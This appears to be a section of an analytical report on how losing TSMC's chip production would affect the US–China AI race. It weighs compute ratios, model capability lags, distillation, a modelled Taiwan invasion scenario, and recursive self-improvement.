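If China ramps up chip production slowly, two more years of TSMC's production would roughly double the US–China compute ratio three years after the loss. If China ramps up quickly, the extra two years would not improve the ratio, because China would make 46 million H100e from 2029 to 2031, compared with 9.5 million from 2027 to 2029. The delay would still give the United States a much larger stock of compute, but it would also give China time to build the factories that matter most once TSMC's production is lost.

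## Whether a smaller compute lead means a smaller capability lead

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly three to eight months, although the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. So far, the compute lead has produced a much smaller capability lead than its size would suggest, because methods spread quickly between the two countries and American companies use only a small part of their chips to train any one model. The compute lead could matter more if AI systems took over most of the research.

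### How far behind Chinese models are

On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind Anthropic's models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before December 3. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until the next strong Chinese release.

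Most other measurements give a longer lag. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) measures hacking and other security skills. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates a model's general ability from its scores on many tests and each test's difficulty. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

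| What the test measures | Model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Cyber skills, October (Barry) | GLM-5.3, from Z.AI | 6 to 7 |
| Task length, September (Mozilla) | Best open-weight models | 4.4 |
| General ability, July (scaling01) | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| General ability, April (CAISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |

On the ECI, the average Chinese lag since 2023 is seven months, and it has ranged from four to 14, according to Epoch AI.

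Several of these comparisons are between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. This is a reasonable stand-in for the gap between the US and China because the best open models are Chinese. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open model, is about six months behind them by Raschka's measure. But these comparisons omit any better Chinese model that its developer keeps closed.

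Public tests probably understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to tests they can see. SemiAnalysis shows that old tests can also understate the lag. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o on the benchmarks of that period, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5, but OpenAI had already moved on to its first reasoning models.

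The lags in the table are measured back to when an American model first reached the Chinese model's level. Scaling01 also estimates that the two fastest-improving Chinese developers will each need almost nine months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. Unreleased models widen the gap further. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview by February 24, six weeks before the announcement.

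### How large a lag the compute ratio would predict

A simple formula gives a sense of how surprising these lags are. Suppose capability depends only on effective compute, meaning raw computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If the leader has R times as much as the follower, and effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, then:

lag in years = ln R ÷ ln G

If R is 7 and compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the lag would be just over two years, several times the measured lag.

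Better methods account for much of the difference. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Dylan Patel, the host says the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold a year. If both countries get those savings at the same time, G rises to 2.5 × 3 = 7.5, and the predicted lag falls to about a year. The rest of the difference must come from how the two countries use their chips, or from Chinese developers learning directly from American models.

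### How methods spread

Chinese developers don't have to repeat most American experiments. AI Futures Project says algorithmic secrets leak easily. Researchers can learn a good deal about a model by talking to it and reading what its developer publishes, and companies hire each other's staff. Most leading Chinese developers also publish details of their models. *Two Loops* (2026), a report from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, credits this openness with faster progress among Chinese labs.

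Chinese developers also distill American models, which means they train a weaker model on a stronger model's answers to questions or demonstrations of tasks. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them to make 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to improve an Alibaba model.

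Sources disagree about how much of the narrowing gap distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it only one factor, alongside engineering, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer. The timing gives Washington's view some support, because scaling01 finds that Chinese models have improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025. But the same pattern could appear without any distillation, because following a known path is easier than finding one.

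A better test began this autumn, when American companies became more effective at blocking distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI has missed the planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed the new safeguards. That suggests distillation does matter, at least for the largest Chinese models.

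Moonshot's plans are evidence that compute matters too. It expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Suppose every release arrived two months behind the American frontier and no other Chinese company released anything as good in between. China's lag would then average five months with a release every six months, and eight months with one a year.

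A developer can't easily surpass a model by distilling it. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on distillation too much would leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. If losing TSMC slowed American progress, Chinese companies would have less to copy, and their progress would slow too. American companies short of chips might also ration access to their best models, but a distillation project that needs only 5,000 answers would still be hard to stop.

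### Getting more from fewer chips

A shortage of compute has pushed Chinese developers to be more efficient. Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4, which builds on a 750-billion-parameter model, perform as well as models three or four times as large. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was among the best models at writing kernels, the low-level programs that determine how fast a chip runs an AI model. Faster kernels let researchers run more experiments on the same hardware.

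Chinese companies are not necessarily more efficient overall. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 generally needs more computation than American models to reach an answer. AI Futures Project argues that Western models comparable to DeepSeek's R1 probably gave better performance for their price. Early reports said R1 had cost $6 million to train, but a later analysis put the true cost nearer $1.6 billion.

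### What American companies do with their chips

American companies spread their compute across many kinds of work. Patel estimates that Anthropic will have more than 5 gigawatts of computing power by the end of 2026, while the leading Chinese labs have 100 to 200 megawatts at most, except for ByteDance, which has considerably more. On those figures, Anthropic would have at least 25 times as much as a typical leading Chinese lab, a wider gap than the one between the United States and China overall.

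Yet Patel thinks the difference "doesn't matter that much" at the moment, because a lab uses only 10% of its compute to develop the models it releases. Patel says about 40% goes to serving customers and 50% to research, such as testing new designs. The main training run for Anthropic's Mythos used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. Adding more chips to a single run is hard, partly because they have to stay synchronized.

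A Chinese lab that put half its chips into one run would have 50 to 100 megawatts for it. Anthropic's advantage in that run would be two- to fourfold, which gives a lag of four to eight months under the formula. This closely matches the measured lags, but partly by luck, since a megawatt of Chinese chips does less work than a megawatt of new Nvidia chips. Still, the calculation shows how a 25-fold advantage can produce a lag of only a few months.

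The other 90% is also useful. Research compute produces methods that later leak to everyone, so American companies in effect fund some of China's progress. Serving customers brings in money for more chips. Patel says a megawatt costs $10 million to $15 million and has earned Anthropic as much as $50 million. Serving customers also produces user feedback, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead in some areas by training directly on that feedback.

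If TSMC's production stopped, companies spending extra revenue on chips would mostly bid up the price of existing ones. American companies would then have a strong reason to move chips from serving customers to research. Halving the share that serves customers would raise the share for research and development from 60% to 80%, giving it a third more compute. Chinese companies could do the same, but they have much less compute to move.

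### Why the lag could grow while the ratio shrinks

The capability lag is measured in time, so it also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. At the two growth rates used above, additional compute accounts for about 45% of progress (ln 2.5 ÷ ln 7.5) and better methods for the rest. If the supply of new chips stopped, progress would slow by nearly half even if methods kept improving as fast as before. Methods would probably improve more slowly too, because testing new ideas takes compute.

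A capability gap takes longer to close when progress is slower. In the five-year projection with a small American supply and a slow Chinese ramp, the compute ratio falls to 5.3 and the American stock ends up growing about 20% a year. If methods still improved threefold a year, G would be 3.6 and the predicted lag would rise from about 12 months to 16. With a fast Chinese ramp, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the lag to about four months.

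These figures are too high because the formula already overstates today's lag, but the trend they show is more reliable. China could gain on the United States in compute for several years while its best models fell more months behind.

### The case that compute decides in the end

The AI Futures Project forecast that China would lag only slightly, even though it thinks compute decides the race. In *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, China trails the United States, which has five times as much compute, by three to six months through 2028.

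AI Futures Project attributes the small lag it forecast to how each country divides its chips. It assumed that China would start pooling compute in 2026 and put 10% of the world's total into a single national project, while the leading American company would have 15% to 20%, only one and a half to two times as much. The forecast lag has held up well, but this explanation has not, because the leading Chinese labs are still small and separate, judging by Patel's figures. China has stayed close without the concentration of compute that the group thought it would need, which counts somewhat against the view that compute determines the capability lead.

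It also concludes that Chinese talent couldn't make up for having fewer chips. In its model, a thousand times as many top researchers would speed up progress only 25-fold, because they would run short of compute for experiments. It therefore argues that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times would make very little difference.

The comparison weakens the talent argument less than it seems to. If returns diminish at a constant rate, speed grows as the number of researchers to the power of about 0.47, since 1,000^0.47 is roughly 25. Doubling the researchers would then speed up progress by about 40%, and quadrupling them would nearly double it, which would matter in a race measured in months. The group's stronger reply is that China may not have more talent, because American companies recruit from all over the world.

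In its best argument, the group expects the decisive period to come in 2027 and 2028, before China can make enough good chips of its own. The group agrees that China would be in a strong position if that period came in the 2030s. Losing TSMC could itself cause that delay by slowing American progress while China kept building fabs.

### A model of the race after an invasion

*AI 2027* doesn't include an invasion of Taiwan. A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), adds one and asks whether the United States would still have enough of a lead to slow down and make its AI safe.

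It follows two fictional companies from the scenario, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent. Each month, a company's research output equals the square root of its compute, C:

total research = √C₁ + √C₂ + √C₃ + …

Four times the compute therefore produces twice the research. The other inputs are:

| Input | OpenBrain | DeepCent |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in May 2025, operations a month | 6.4 × 10²⁶ | 7.2 × 10²⁵ |
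| Growth before an invasion | 3.4-fold a year | 5-fold a year |
| Gain from taking over rivals' compute | 2.5-fold, at the invasion | 2.5-fold, in May 2026 |
| Effect of the invasion on new supply | Falls 12- to 18-fold | None |

In January 2027, DeepCent may also steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model. The code then raises DeepCent's research total to OpenBrain's.

The post concludes that if China invades Taiwan in March 2026 and also steals the model weights, American leadership lasts only three months. If the invasion comes in November 2026 instead, American leadership lasts eight months. If China invades but doesn't steal the weights, the United States keeps its lead.

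The printed code gives a slightly worse result for the United States. It stops when one company reaches a fixed research total, roughly what OpenBrain would have reached in early 2028 without an invasion or a merger. With a March 2026 invasion and an 18-fold cut, OpenBrain reaches that total about three months before DeepCent if there is no theft, but less than a month after DeepCent if there is. The theft more than doubles DeepCent's research total in a single step, so it affects the result about as much as the invasion does.

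A second version makes research proportional to compute, on the theory that AI systems will do the research and more chips will run more of these systems. With the theft, the two companies draw level 41 months after May 2025 if the invasion comes in November 2026, and 37 months after if it comes in March.

The model's invasion dates have passed, but it is still useful because its assumptions are explicit. The least plausible is that an invasion wouldn't affect China's chip supply, so DeepCent's compute keeps growing fivefold a year. If China's total compute grew at that rate, it would add about 20 million H100e in 2027, roughly 20 times what its fabs are likely to supply. American supply also recovers too easily in the model. After the cut, it grows 3.4-fold a year again, which would reverse even an 18-fold loss in under two and a half years.

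More realistic compute supplies would change the answer. If the United States kept five times as much compute as China, it would do research more than twice as fast under the square-root rule. A theft would briefly make the two sides equal, but then the American lead would start to grow again.

The post's use of a square root has a weak basis. It comes from a remark in *AI 2027* that speeding up algorithmic progress fourfold would roughly double overall progress, because algorithms account for about half of it. That calculation averages the half that speeds up fourfold with the half that doesn't change, (4 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2.5, which is close to the square root of 4. For a hundredfold speed-up, the average would be about 50, but the square root would be only 10. The remark is also about the pace of algorithmic progress, while the post applies it to compute.

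OpenAI's budget suggests that compute has a stronger effect. AI Futures Project says the company spends six times as much on compute as on labor. In a standard economic model, a company that divides its budget well spends on each input in proportion to that input's exponent. OpenAI's spending, excluding the 40% of compute that serves customers, therefore implies an exponent of nearly 0.8 for compute, which is between the values in the post's two versions.

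The model also leaves out ordinary copying. DeepCent learns nothing from OpenBrain until it steals the weights, when it learns everything at once. In reality, Chinese labs regularly get ideas and model outputs from American ones, so China's position without a theft is better than in the model, and it would gain less from a theft.

### If AI speeds up its own development

Recursive self-improvement means using AI to build better AI. Rhodium Group treats it as a spectrum, since AI companies have long used their models to write code and improve how chips run. Full recursive self-improvement would mean models building their successors without human help, which Rhodium Group says isn't possible yet but may be getting close.

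A loss of TSMC well before that point would slow both countries, because their human researchers would have less compute for experiments. Chinese developers could keep copying while their fabs expanded. The American lead might last for years, but problems with the recovery could shrink it.

After that point, the stock of chips already installed would matter more than the yearly supply of new ones. AI researchers working in existing American data centres could make each chip more productive through better software. The podcast's host suggests that self-improvement could deliver three to six years of progress in one year. If the United States started six months before China, it would be ahead by one and a half to three years of progress at today's pace when China started. China could no longer catch up just by getting new chips sooner.

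Compute could still limit software progress because improvements have to be tested. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might use up the easy improvements and slow down. Patel expects that as AI automates more of the research, training will take a larger share of a lab's compute or become harder to separate from other uses, so a compute gap that hardly matters now could matter much more.

Stolen weights would help China less in this period than in the LessWrong model. China could run the same AI researchers as the United States, but with a seventh of the compute, it could run only about a seventh as many copies at the same speed. To catch up, it would probably need a second breakthrough of its own or many more chips.

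Rhodium Group describes a dispute in Washington over whether such a lead would be decisive. Anthropic and many supporters of strict export controls think full self-improvement may be only months away and that the United States has limited time to use its compute lead. They also want that lead for safety reasons, because they think the country can risk slowing its own development only if China slows down too. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, and his allies instead see self-improvement as one more step in ordinary AI development, and they warn that tighter controls would speed up China's efforts to supply itself.

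Neither side can point to a case of full self-improvement, so the evidence is indirect. Models already do some of the work of improving AI, which fits a gradual change, but progress could still speed up sharply later. If Huang's side is right, China would have years to turn new fabs into better models, and how fast it could make memory and processors would matter a great deal. If Anthropic's side is right, the outcome would depend mostly on how many chips each country had installed when self-improvement began. A loss of TSMC in 2027 would help China most if it came early enough to delay the start of self-improvement.
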